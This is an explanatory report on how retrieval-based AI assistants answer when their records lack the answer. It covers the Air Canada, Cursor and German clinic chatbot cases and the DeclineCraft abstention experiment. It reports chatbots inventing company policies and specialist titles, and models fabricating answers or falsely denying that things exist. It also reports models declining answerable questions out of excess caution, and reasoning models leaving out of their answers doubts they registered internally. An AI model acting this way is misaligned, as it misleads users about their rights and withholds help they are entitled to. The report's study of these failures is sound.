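# How AI assistants that answer from an organisation's records handle questions the records do not cover

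## How an assistant answers from records, and the ways the records can fall short

Many companies, public bodies and clinics run an AI assistant that answers questions from the organisation's own documents. When someone asks about expenses or refunds, for example, a program searches the organisation's policies, manuals and past cases for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes the reply. Those documents are the assistant's records, which engineers also call its knowledge base or corpus. The technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), dates from 2020.

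Several of the practitioners interviewed for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025) liked that they could easily update the records their assistants answer from, and one hoped to lose less knowledge when key people left. *EvidenT* (2026) describes heavy use in a one-month pilot, in which 55 employees asked an assistant about 4,000 questions, or more than seventy each. The assistant searched wikis, policy manuals and product documentation. Such records cannot answer every question employees ask, and the difficulty lies in what the assistant writes when the answer is missing.

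### One question, from handbook to reply

An invented company's staff handbook grants sixteen weeks of parental leave at full pay to employees on German contracts and twelve weeks to employees on British ones. (These benefits are also invented and are unrelated to either country's law.) The handbook has no rule for Polish contracts. An employee in Kraków tells the company's AI assistant that she has a Polish contract and asks how many weeks of parental leave she gets at full pay.

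Before she asks, a program splits the handbook into passages. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) describe a pipeline they built to resemble those in industrial use. For one set of documents, they used passages of 128 tokens, or about a hundred words (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring passages overlapped by 25 tokens to reduce the harm when a cut falls in the middle of a thought. Cuts can still cause errors. In one of their examples, the sentence about a company's new online booking platform fell just outside the passage, and the assistant replied that the records did not specify the platform. Similarly, if the heading "German contracts" lands in one passage of the handbook and "sixteen weeks" in the next, the second passage seems to grant sixteen weeks to everybody.

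An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. When a question arrives, the same model embeds it, and the program scores each passage by its similarity to the question. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Leung and colleagues' program kept the eight passages with the highest scores. A second language model ranked those eight by relevance, and the program passed on the top five.

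A search of this kind returns the eight nearest passages however far away they are. When the records contain no Polish passage, it returns the German and British ones, which score well because they match the question in nearly everything except the country. Company documents are also unusually similar to one another. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, generated half a million documents for a fictional technology company and measured how closely a document resembled its ten nearest neighbours. The average similarity was 0.83, the same as in real documents from their own firm, compared with 0.69 in a collection of web pages. The right passage and several wrong ones can therefore score almost the same.

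Finally, the program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the five passages and the question. Leung and colleagues instructed their model to answer from the given context, to be concise, to cite the document it used, and to write "I don't know!" if it did not know. The model then writes the reply, in which the employee in Kraków may read that the handbook covers only Germany and Britain, or may read "sixteen weeks" with a citation of the German passage.

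### Two sources in one answer

The model also has parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without looking anything up. This probably includes a good deal about Polish employment law. The procedure does not separate this knowledge from the handbook, so a single sentence of the reply can combine a company rule with a statute the model reproduces imperfectly, and the employee cannot tell which part came from which source. Leung and colleagues give an example from accounting. Their documents did not contain a company's total liabilities at the end of 2019, but the model added and subtracted several sums in a way that looked like bookkeeping and reported $85 million.

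Some vendors let an organisation control whether its assistant may answer from the model's own knowledge. AWS's *Using global controls in Amazon Q Business* describes a setting that allows this when the search finds nothing; by default, the assistant keeps to company data. (Amazon closed the product to new customers on 31 July 2026.) Microsoft's *Knowledge sources summary* documents a similar setting in Copilot Studio, its tool for building assistants. With general knowledge turned off, the software blocks any reply for which the assistant consulted no source or tool. It does not check whether the answer came from what the assistant found, and Microsoft states that the model may still blend general knowledge with what it retrieves. An undated Microsoft support article describes a customer who had turned the setting off and still found learned knowledge mixed into the answers.

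Retrieved text can override what a model learned in training (its parametric knowledge), even when the text is wrong. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports a test on questions that GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1, both old models by now, had answered correctly without any documents. Given wholly wrong passages, each model dropped its correct answer in about 56 or 57 per cent of cases. By contrast, *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) reports that parametric knowledge has more influence in the later stages of a model's computation, and retrieved text has less. Both findings can be true, since retrieved text may still decide the answer after its influence has weakened. The keynote paper *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes how and when models use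 or ignore retrieved text as "still poorly understood".

A careful reader would check the citation, but a model can cite a passage because its wording matches the answer, regardless of what the answer was based on. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) showed this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They had a model answer a question from five passages and cite one of them. Then they copied four words of the answer into a passage the model had not cited, changed nothing else, and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. On three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words for between 9 and 15 per cent of the cited claims. On a set drawn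 from other web pages, it did so for 3 per cent. These figures do not give the share of wrong citations in daily use, because the models were small and the words were planted deliberately.

### Five ways the records can fall short

If the handbook had no chapter on parental leave, the nearest passages would be about sick leave or holidays. This is the easiest gap to notice, because even the best match is plainly about something else. The assistant should say that it found nothing on parental leave and name someone who can answer.

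The handbook as first described produces a near miss, where the records cover the subject but do not contain the particular answer. A good assistant tells the employee that the handbook has rules for German and British contracts but none for Polish ones, and sends her to the personnel department. The recent evidence is encouraging but limited. For twenty of their questions, Sun and colleagues had a program read a cluster of related documents and write a question just beyond what those documents covered. GPT-5.4 answered the questions and acknowledged the gap in all twenty, whichever of three search methods supplied the documents. But a system that failed on 14 per cent of such questions would still get all twenty right about 5 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 also graded the answers. Weaker models do worse. The small model that Leung and colleagues used said that a company traded its shares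 on the New York Stock Exchange, based on passages that only mentioned New York.

The records may also be out of date. For example, the company may have adopted a Polish rule last week, while the assistant is searching a copy of the handbook from January. The assistant can't distinguish this from a near miss using the retrieved passages alone. The problem is worse for the employee's colleague in Berlin. If the company has since raised the German allowance to eighteen weeks, the old passage matches his question perfectly but is wrong, and the assistant can't detect the error from similarity scores. The assistant should give the date of its records along with the answer, and look for a newer version where it has access to one.

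Sometimes the question lacks a detail the assistant needs. Suppose the handbook does have a Polish rule, ten weeks in general and fourteen after two years' service, but the employee has not said when she joined. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of tests for questions that models should decline, separates details missing from the supplied text from details missing from the question. The distinction matters because searching the handbook further will not reveal her start date, though a personnel file might, if the assistant is allowed to read it. The assistant should ask her, or give both figures with the condition for each. In practice, systems seldom ask. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested research agents, programs that search and write reports on their own, on questions with key details left out. Most often the agents proceeded without indicating that anything was missing. When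 they did acknowledge the ambiguity, they usually stated an assumption and continued, which did not reliably improve the answer.

The last possibility is that the handbook has a clear Polish rule, in an annex on "family absence", but the search misses it. Engineers use the term "sufficient context" for retrieved material that contains enough to answer the question. The model can judge only whether it has sufficient context, because it receives five passages and not the whole handbook. So it may say that the company has no Polish rule, which is false here but would be honest in a near miss.

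Searches often miss relevant documents that are in the records. In Sun and colleagues' test, a search by embeddings found 46 per cent of the documents needed, and a keyword search found 68 per cent. Leung and colleagues checked 377 wrong answers by hand and marked the earliest step that had failed in each. In 284 of them, three quarters, the fault arose in splitting, searching or ranking, before the model began to write its answer. When they split documents at sentence ends and passed more passages to the model, the number of wrong answers to 3,108 questions fell from 832 to 534. An assistant should therefore search again in other words, or by another method, before it gives up. If it still finds nothing, it is safer to say "I found no rule" than "there is no rule", because the search may have missed one.

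Records can also contain the answer but contradict each other. For example, one document may give ten weeks and another twelve. If one replaces the other, *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) recommends that the assistant follow the newer one, and it may mention the older. Without dates, the assistant can only show both and refer the employee to someone with authority to decide. According to *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), small models tend to answer whatever they receive, large ones refuse too often, and both handle contradictory passages badly. If the search returns only the superseded document, the model cannot detect the conflict at all.

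### What the assistant can reply

Seven kinds of reply cover nearly everything an assistant might write to the employee in Kraków.

| Response | What she might read | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Ten weeks at full pay, under the Polish annex of January 2026." | The retrieved passages contain the rule and she meets its conditions |
| Marked estimate | "I found no Polish rule. The German and British rules suggest twelve to sixteen weeks, but this is a guess." | A rough figure is of use to her and she can see what it rests on |
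| Question back | "How long have you worked for the company?" | The rule depends on a fact about her |
| Referral | "I have passed your question to the personnel department." | A colleague can settle it |
| Abstention | "The passages I found do not cover Polish contracts." | The available information does not support an answer |
| Premise denial | "The company offers no parental leave on Polish contracts." | Never: it claims without support that the thing does not exist |
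| Fabrication | "You get sixteen weeks at full pay." | Never: neither the records nor reliable knowledge supports it |

An assistant can combine these approaches, and abstaining with a referral is often the best option. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes an imaginary firm whose assistant cannot tell whether parental leave covers adoption. The assistant sends the personnel team a short question with three possible replies and stores the answer for the next person who asks.

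Premise denial has its own row because it is easily mistaken for caution. Leung and colleagues asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The documents didn't cover this, but the model replied that the company had raised nothing. A reader who would distrust an invented sum might well accept that answer. The employee in Kraków might give up a benefit she has if the assistant told her it did not exist.

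A fabrication remains one even if it turns out to be true. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, apply this strictly when they train models. They sort questions by whether the model can usually answer them without documents, and by whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. If at least one of the two holds, they want an answer. If neither does, they want "I don't know", and they mark even the correct answer as the wrong response, because the model could only have hit on it by luck. (Ordinary training, they note, rewards guessing.)

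That is a good rule for general knowledge, but it needs adjusting for a staff assistant. Suppose the handbook has no Polish rule, but the model can state the Polish statute correctly. Under this scheme the model should simply answer, but she asked what the company grants. The statute could help her only if the reply made clear that it was the statute and came from outside the company's records.

Testers disagree about which replies to count as acceptable. In *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024) used the question "Is a pet allowed?", which leaves out the place, and accepted a refusal, a request for clarification or a balanced answer that considered several possibilities. If an employee asks a similarly incomplete question about how much leave she has, only a request for clarification brings her closer to the number. An assistant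 can therefore score highly for acceptable replies that are polite but of little use.

### Counting answers and errors

An assistant that declines every question never gives a wrong answer, so any measure of errors needs to be paired with coverage, the share of questions the assistant answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose the staff assistant receives ten questions, and for each one the program records the similarity score of the best passage. The personnel department has checked what the model would write if it answered all ten:

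| Score | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

If the assistant answers all ten questions, coverage is 100 per cent and risk is 40 per cent. If it answers only when the score is at least 0.70, it answers six questions and gets one wrong, so coverage falls to 60 per cent and risk to about 17 per cent. It then doesn't answer the question at 0.62, which it would have got right. Raising the threshold to 0.85 cuts risk to zero, but seven of the ten people get no answer, including three who could have had a correct one. The wrong answer at 0.84 could well be the one to the Polish question, since the German passage resembles that question so closely.

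Coverage and risk depend on the chosen threshold. To judge the signal independently of the threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table has six correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The three highest-scoring answers are all correct, and each scores higher than all four wrong answers, which accounts for 12 pairs. The correct answers at 0.80 and 0.75 each score higher than three wrong answers, and the one at 0.62 scores higher than two. The correct answer therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

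Here 60 per cent of the answers are right, although the AUROC is 0.83, because AUROC does not measure the share of right answers. It also does not determine where to set the bar, which depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a missing one. An employee planning six months of parental leave will set it higher than someone looking for the canteen's opening hours.

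## Two support chatbots that stated rules their companies did not have

A wrong answer can harm the company as well as the person who asked. In the two best-known examples, chatbots at the airline Air Canada and the software firm Anysphere each told a customer about a rule that the company did not have. The evidence supports the usual description of the failure only for Anysphere, though commentators often apply it to both cases.

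### Air Canada's two versions of one rule

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares it offers people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), reproduces part of the reply from a screenshot. The chatbot stated that customers who had to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form.

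The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to the airline's own page on bereavement travel, which contained the correct rule. Customers could not claim the discount after they had completed their travel.

Moffatt also telephoned the airline that day, and an employee put the reduced fare at about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee said whether customers could claim it afterwards. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of C$1,640.36 and applied for the refund on 17 November, the day before the flight home. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to the tribunal. The tribunal is an online body in British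 Columbia that decides claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The "separate entity" wording is Rivers's paraphrase, though later accounts often attribute the argument to the airline. Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff (its conditions of carriage), but it did not submit the relevant part, so Rivers could not assess them.

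Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. This requires a claimant to show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. Rivers found the airline negligent because it had not explained why its web page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

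He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what the tickets cost and what they would have cost at the reduced fare. By his own itemised figures, the award should have been C$670.88, but he made two errors in the addition. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision does not identify the kind of program that produced the reply, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many support chatbots chose among replies that staff had written in advance. If this was one of them, a person wrote the 90-day rule, perhaps from an older policy or by mistake. A language model could also have produced it. Either way, the airline's website contained the right answer, so a gap in the records did not cause the error. A program that declines to answer when it finds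 nothing relevant might well have given the same wrong reply, but an employee who compared the chatbot's answer with the linked page would have caught the error.

### Cursor's one-device rule

Anysphere sells Cursor, an AI assistant for programmers. In April 2025 the program began logging some users out when they moved from one computer to another. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", a bot. Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, quotes Sam's explanation that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that Sam called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Anysphere had no such policy.

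Programmers often use several machines, so the supposed rule mattered to them. The customer posted the reply on Reddit, the story spread there and on the forum Hacker News, and other users said they were cancelling. One said he ran ten machines at once and did not want ten subscriptions. The company took three hours to respond, by Fisher's account. Its co-founder Michael Truell then wrote on Reddit that "we have no such policy" and that customers were free to use several machines. He blamed an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He added that the company had recently changed how it secured users' sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the logouts. According to eWeek, Truell later confirmed that the change had caused them, and the company refunded affected users and began to label support replies written by AI.

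The extent of the damage is uncertain because nobody has published a count of the cancellations, and accounts differ on how many people received the false rule. Fisher describes one customer, while a New York Times article listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* mentions several. The false rule could also have kept useful information from the engineers who had to find the bug, because a customer who believes that a logout is company policy has little reason to report it as a fault.

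Little more is known about how this bot worked than about how Air Canada's did. The AI Incident Database lists the developer of the language model as unknown, and the company did not answer Goldman's request for comment. None of these accounts shows whether the bot searched any support documents before it replied, or what, if anything, those documents said about the security change. The change was recent, so the documents may not have explained the logouts yet. In that case, the bot could have replied that it found no explanation and passed the message to an employee.

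PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) attributes both incidents to a system that did not recognise that it lacked the answer. This fits Cursor, where the one-device rule did not exist. For Air Canada it is speculation, since the bot may have had a wrong answer in its script. If so, correcting the script might have been enough to prevent a repeat, whereas Anysphere needed a bot that could tell users it had no explanation.

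### How far the Air Canada ruling reaches

*Moffatt* is cited worldwide but has very little legal reach. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) points out that it does not bind courts in England and Wales. Nor does it bind courts in South Africa, according to the lawyers Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, or in the United States, according to a commentary on Mondaq. Soon after the decision, the Canadian National Magazine predicted that the rules on AI and corporate liability would probably not come from a small claims court. PYMNTS therefore claims too much when it writes that the ruling "established" companies' liability for what their AI systems state.

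The decision is more useful as an example of a tribunal settling such a dispute with ordinary law. Rivers needed only the rules that would apply to a misleading web page. Legal 500 expects an English court to reason similarly, and Durman and colleagues consider it plausible that a South African court would too, though no reported case there has tested the question.

The tribunal compensated one customer for relying on a false statement. It did not make the 90-day rule a term of Air Canada's contracts. According to the commentary on Mondaq, a chatbot's wrong answer does not automatically amend a contract, although it may mislead a customer or make the company miss a legal deadline. Under the tribunal's reasoning, a Cursor user might have had a claim if they had bought a second subscription because of Sam's email, but not if the email had only annoyed them.

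The decision also gives companies little idea of how much care they must take. Air Canada offered no evidence about its chatbot, so Rivers did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough. Legal 500 lists this among the unsettled questions, along with how often a company must check the answers and which warnings to users are effective. According to the Mondaq commentary, a general notice about possible errors may do little to protect a company whose chatbot has access to the customer's account, answers without qualification and makes it hard to reach a person.

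There was apparently no comparable decision in the United States by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). However, a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

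### A clinic's chatbot and two specialist titles that do not exist

A German court has since ruled on a case closer to this report's subject, involving a company's own chatbot. Aesthetify GmbH offers cosmetic treatments, and its two managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Neither is a specialist (*Facharzt*), a title German doctors earn through recognised further training and an examination. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the clinic's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued. When the user asked which title they held, it replied that they were specialists in "aesthetic medicine". Asked again whether they were specialists, it gave the field as "aesthetic treatments". Neither of the last two titles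 exists. All three replies ended by offering an appointment.

According to the judgment, the clinic said that an outside firm had built the chatbot using only the contents of a vector database (a store of embeddings), such as the clinic's web texts and its answers to common questions. The association did not concede this, but both sides agreed that those texts contained no false claim about the directors' qualifications. But the website had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors at the clinic, including one in plastic surgery. If the chatbot could search those passages, this was a near miss, because the records discussed specialists at the clinic but gave no specialist title for the two directors. Nobody has shown which passages, if any, the chatbot retrieved.

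On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the replies as the company's own commercial conduct and found them misleading under German unfair competition law. The company had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on the answers, but the court replied that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could limit what it wrote. The company also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would check the answers. The judges knew of no general experience that supported this. They thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that a company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it.

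Unlike Moffatt, the association did not have to show that a patient had relied on the replies and lost money. The court ordered the company to stop making the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. DLA Piper suggests that the two decisions may be part of a trend towards liability that is strict in effect, so a company would be liable for false statements however careful it had been. Two cases are weak evidence for a trend, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the German decision as not final in June 2026, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The Hamm judges also left open whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. Later in May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in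 Munich, held a search engine's operator directly liable for false claims in its AI-generated overviews, but those claims were about other companies, not the operator's own services.

The clinic had repaired its chatbot long before the judgment. It switched the chatbot off when the warning letter arrived, then had it instructed to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt*, and added a filter that suppresses the word in replies. In the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court treats the ease of this repair as evidence that the company controlled the chatbot and could reasonably have prevented the error before launch, since patients were bound to ask about qualifications. But the repair deals only with that word. It may well hide the genuine titles of the clinic's other doctors, and it doesn't help a patient who asks about a treatment or a price that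 the web texts do not mention.

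## Questions about things newer than the records: the DeclineCraft experiment

None of the three companies has shown which passages its chatbot retrieved, so their cases don't show how often assistants go wrong when the records lack an answer. Measuring that requires records with known gaps. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) created such gaps from the wiki of the video game Minecraft for *DECLINECRAFT*, an experiment that appeared in October. The game's developers keep adding items and creatures, and wiki contributors write a page for each one. A model that can search only the older pages has no source for a question about a newer item, just as an assistant that searches January's handbook has none for a leave rule adopted since.

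### How the researchers made the gaps

Thakur and colleagues took 2,642 wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025 and split them into 11,612 passages, which served as the records. The facts for questions that the records could not answer came from another 170 pages, which contributors created between April 2025 and September 2026.

A language model wrote the questions. It read three random passages from the old pages and made up a short scene, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. A program then found the five passages most similar to the scene and picked one at random. It searched the old pages for answerable questions and the new pages for unanswerable ones. The model chose a fact from the selected passage and wrote a question about it. A different model checked each question against the old pages. The researchers also read all the unanswerable questions and replaced 21 malformed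 ones, including one about a monster wielding a diamond sword, which the game does not allow. The final set had 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

A model might still recognise the unanswerable questions by their wording, so the researchers discarded any that contained a date or words like "new" or "recently". A simple classifier given only the phrasing, with item names removed, could then barely distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones (AUROC 0.57).

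The scenes make the test harder. For 71 per cent of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one of the passages the scene was based on, which was relevant to the player's situation but did not contain the missing fact. When the researchers removed the scenes, ten models acknowledged the gap in 57.4 per cent of cases on average, up from 50.9 per cent. People who write to a support desk often describe their situation before they ask, so tests that leave out this context probably overstate how often assistants acknowledge a gap.

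The models could also have learned about the new items in training. The developers of 16 of the 27 models state when the training knowledge ends, and all of those dates fall before the cut-off. The other 11 models have no published date. The researchers therefore asked all the models the 300 unanswerable questions without giving them any documents. GPT-OSS 120B did best, with 19.8 per cent correct. Its knowledge ends in June 2024, so it must have guessed from older rules, for example that a new copper tool works like the iron one. No model without a published date did better, so there was no sign that these models had learned about the new items. A model could still have known a few of them and scored below 20 per cent.

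### Three replies about copper horse armour

In one question, a player riding a horse towards a fence gate asks how many armour points copper horse armour would provide. The answer is four, but the wiki had no page on this armour until 29 July 2025. The search returned passages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour.

| Model | Reply | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, after one search | The context does not contain the answer. It lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond, and the model would need to know whether copper horse armour exists. | Abstention |
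| Qwen3 32B with thinking, after one search | Copper horse armour is "not a recognized item in the game", so it provides 0 points. Golden horse armour provides 7. | Premise denial |
| Llama 3.3 70B, without a search | Copper horse armour provides 8 points. | Fabrication |

Llama 3.3 abstained on the same question once it had the passages.

Qwen's denial would have been true in March 2025. Thakur and colleagues still count it as an error, because the player is asking later and the old pages don't show what the game contains now. A list supports a denial only if it is complete and up to date, and Qwen had no evidence that these passages were. The denial also led to two other mistakes, a score of zero and a figure for an armour the player had not asked about.

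A player with copper horse armour in her inventory will see at once that the reply is wrong. Thakur and colleagues worry more about AI agents that act on another system's answers, because an agent may not notice that the denial has no support. An employee who has only heard a rumour of a new leave rule may not notice either.

### One search helps, and further searches undo part of the gain

Thirteen of the 27 models can answer with or without "thinking", writing out a chain of reasoning before the answer. The researchers tested these models both ways, which made 40 set-ups across all 27 models. Each set-up answered all 1,000 questions without documents, with one search that returned five passages, and with repeated search. In repeated search, the model judged whether its passages were enough and, if not, wrote new queries for up to two further rounds.

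The prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge, since telling them to use only the passages makes them decline many answerable questions too. If neither the passages nor their own knowledge contained the answer, they were to reply that the context did not contain it and name what they would need to know.

| Average over 40 set-ups, in per cent | No search | One search | Repeated search |
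|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions: correct abstention | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Unanswerable questions: premise denial | 32.4 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Unanswerable questions: attempted answer | 50.5 | 29.8 | 36.1 |
| Answerable questions: attempted | 90.6 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| Answerable questions: accuracy | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

Attempted answers to unanswerable questions are responses that neither abstain nor deny the question's premise. Most are fabrications, though a few guesses were correct. The accuracy score gives half a point to partly correct answers and nothing to abstentions.

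With one search, the models correctly abstained more than three times as often, and the rise was statistically significant in 38 of the 40 set-ups. They also attempted more of the answerable questions, so the rise was not due to greater caution alone. Gemma 4 31B's correct abstention rate rose from 6 to 83 per cent, while it attempted about 96 per cent of the answerable questions. The retrieved passages probably help by showing what the records cover. For example, a model asked about copper horse armour can check the question against passages that describe four other kinds, whereas a model working from memory has nothing to check it against.

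Repeated search significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 set-ups and significantly raised it in none, while accuracy hardly changed. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends on how many questions are unanswerable. If 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, repeated search adds about ten unsupported replies and about seven correct answers at these average rates. If only 50 are unanswerable, it adds five unsupported replies and nearly eight correct answers.

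This result does not necessarily contradict the advice that an assistant should search again before it gives up. The first search in DeclineCraft was already good, so there was little left to find. Further rounds could recover much more where the first search misses many documents, as it did in the test on company documents. But the model may also treat whatever those rounds bring back as an answer.

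### How a familiar item replaces the new one

In one example, a player asked about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature the developers added after the cut-off. It has twelve types, depending on the block it absorbs. Without documents, GPT-OSS 120B invented three types. With one search, it found nothing on the creature and correctly abstained. With repeated searches, it also retrieved a page on the Magma Cube, an older creature. It then replied that people sometimes call the Magma Cube a "Sulfur Cube" and that it comes in small, medium and large.

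The new passages described a similar creature with a similar name, but contained no evidence that the two creatures were the same. They also listed three sizes, which the model could mistake for the types the question asked about. A staff assistant could make the same mistake with the German leave rule. Every extra passage gives the model another chance to find something that looks like an answer.

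More text seems to reduce correct abstention in its own right. When a single search returned ten passages instead of five, correct abstention for eleven models fell from 56.8 to 51.7 per cent. With repeated search, it fell to 44.9 per cent. The experiment can't show what caused the rest of the fall, because repeated search changes several things at once. It supplies up to fifteen passages, uses new queries, and makes the model judge whether the passages are enough to answer the question, which is different from judging whether it should answer at all.

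More elaborate searches did not help with abstention either. The researchers tested six kinds of search with twelve models. Keyword search alone gave the highest average abstention, 59.4 per cent, but the least accurate answers with every model. The standard mix of keywords and embeddings gave 54.7 per cent. When another model rewrote the queries and reordered the results, abstention fell to 49.8 per cent, and all twelve models did worse than with the standard mix. Few of the differences for individual models were significant, so this is weaker evidence than the result on repeated search. It would fit the idea that a search which finds closer matches also finds more passages that lead models to answer when they should abstain.

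### When the gap is a search failure

The records contained the answers to all 700 answerable questions, but in 9 per cent of cases the standard search failed to return the passage the question was based on. In those cases, the reply "the context does not contain the answer" would be true of the five passages the search returned but not of the records.

The models seldom gave that reply. After one search they declined fewer than 3 per cent of the answerable questions on average, so they must have attempted at least 6 per cent without the passage the question came from. Sometimes another passage or the model's own knowledge would have been enough. In other cases the model guessed, as it did about copper horse armour.

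Assistants also sometimes decline questions that the records do answer. A player asked which creature would frighten off a cave spider, and the top passage stated that cave spiders are scared of armadillos. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking turned off, replied that the context did not contain the answer. In this setting it had the highest rate of correct abstention of any set-up, 87.7 per cent, but it attempted only 78.7 per cent of the answerable questions. An organisation that compared only correct abstention would choose this assistant, even though it declined about a fifth of the answerable questions.

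### Model size, release date and thinking

Among the 20 models whose weights are public, larger models answered more accurately. The rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.60, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both put the models in the same order. The correlation between size and correct abstention was −0.24, which is not significant. Release date also made no significant difference to correct abstention among all 27 models. With so few models, the tests could have missed a weak relation, but a buyer can't assume that a bigger or newer model will abstain correctly more often. Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters and came out in September 2025, abstained correctly on only 13 per cent of the unanswerable questions after one search.

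The result for release date depends on whether premise denials also count as good replies. If they do, newer models do significantly better, with a correlation of 0.47, and Command A, from March 2025, and the Qwen3.5 family, from February 2026, score almost the same, at 72 and 74 per cent. If denials don't count, Command A scores 70 per cent and Qwen3.5 scores 35 per cent, because Qwen3.5 denied that the item existed in most of the other cases. Newer models seem to invent fewer answers about unfamiliar items, but part of that improvement consists of denials that the items exist.

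Thinking had a similar effect when the models had no documents. It lowered correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 8 of the 13 models. When Thakur and colleagues compared the replies to each question with and without thinking, they found that 372 abstentions became premise denials with thinking, while only 51 replies changed the other way. A plausible explanation is that the model goes through the items it knows, doesn't find the one in the question, and concludes that it doesn't exist.

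After one search, thinking made almost no difference on average, because the six Qwen3 models gained 11.6 points and the other seven models lost 11.6. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking reduced correct abstention from 87.7 to 73.7 per cent but raised accuracy on answerable questions from 56.8 to 69.7 per cent. An organisation therefore has to test whether thinking helps on its own questions.

Earlier evidence against reasoning came from Meta, whose researchers ran *AbstentionBench* on 20 models without search. Abstention was 24 per cent lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models from which they were trained. When given maths and science problems with the background deleted, the reasoning models often invented the missing details and solved the problems anyway. Their final answers often left out doubts that had appeared in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable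 Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

The Meta researchers suspect that training is the cause. In one series of models they tested after each stage of training, abstention got worse when developers began to reward answers that a program could check. Such a reward favours definite answers. Size again made little difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

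Those models are all old, but the pattern has not disappeared. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models decline instructions that a robot cannot sensibly follow, for example because an object is missing. Models in the GPT-5.4 family declined less often when they reasoned more, and their size had little effect. Instructions to a robot differ greatly from questions about a handbook, so this is only indirect evidence for staff assistants.

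### A study in which search made abstention worse

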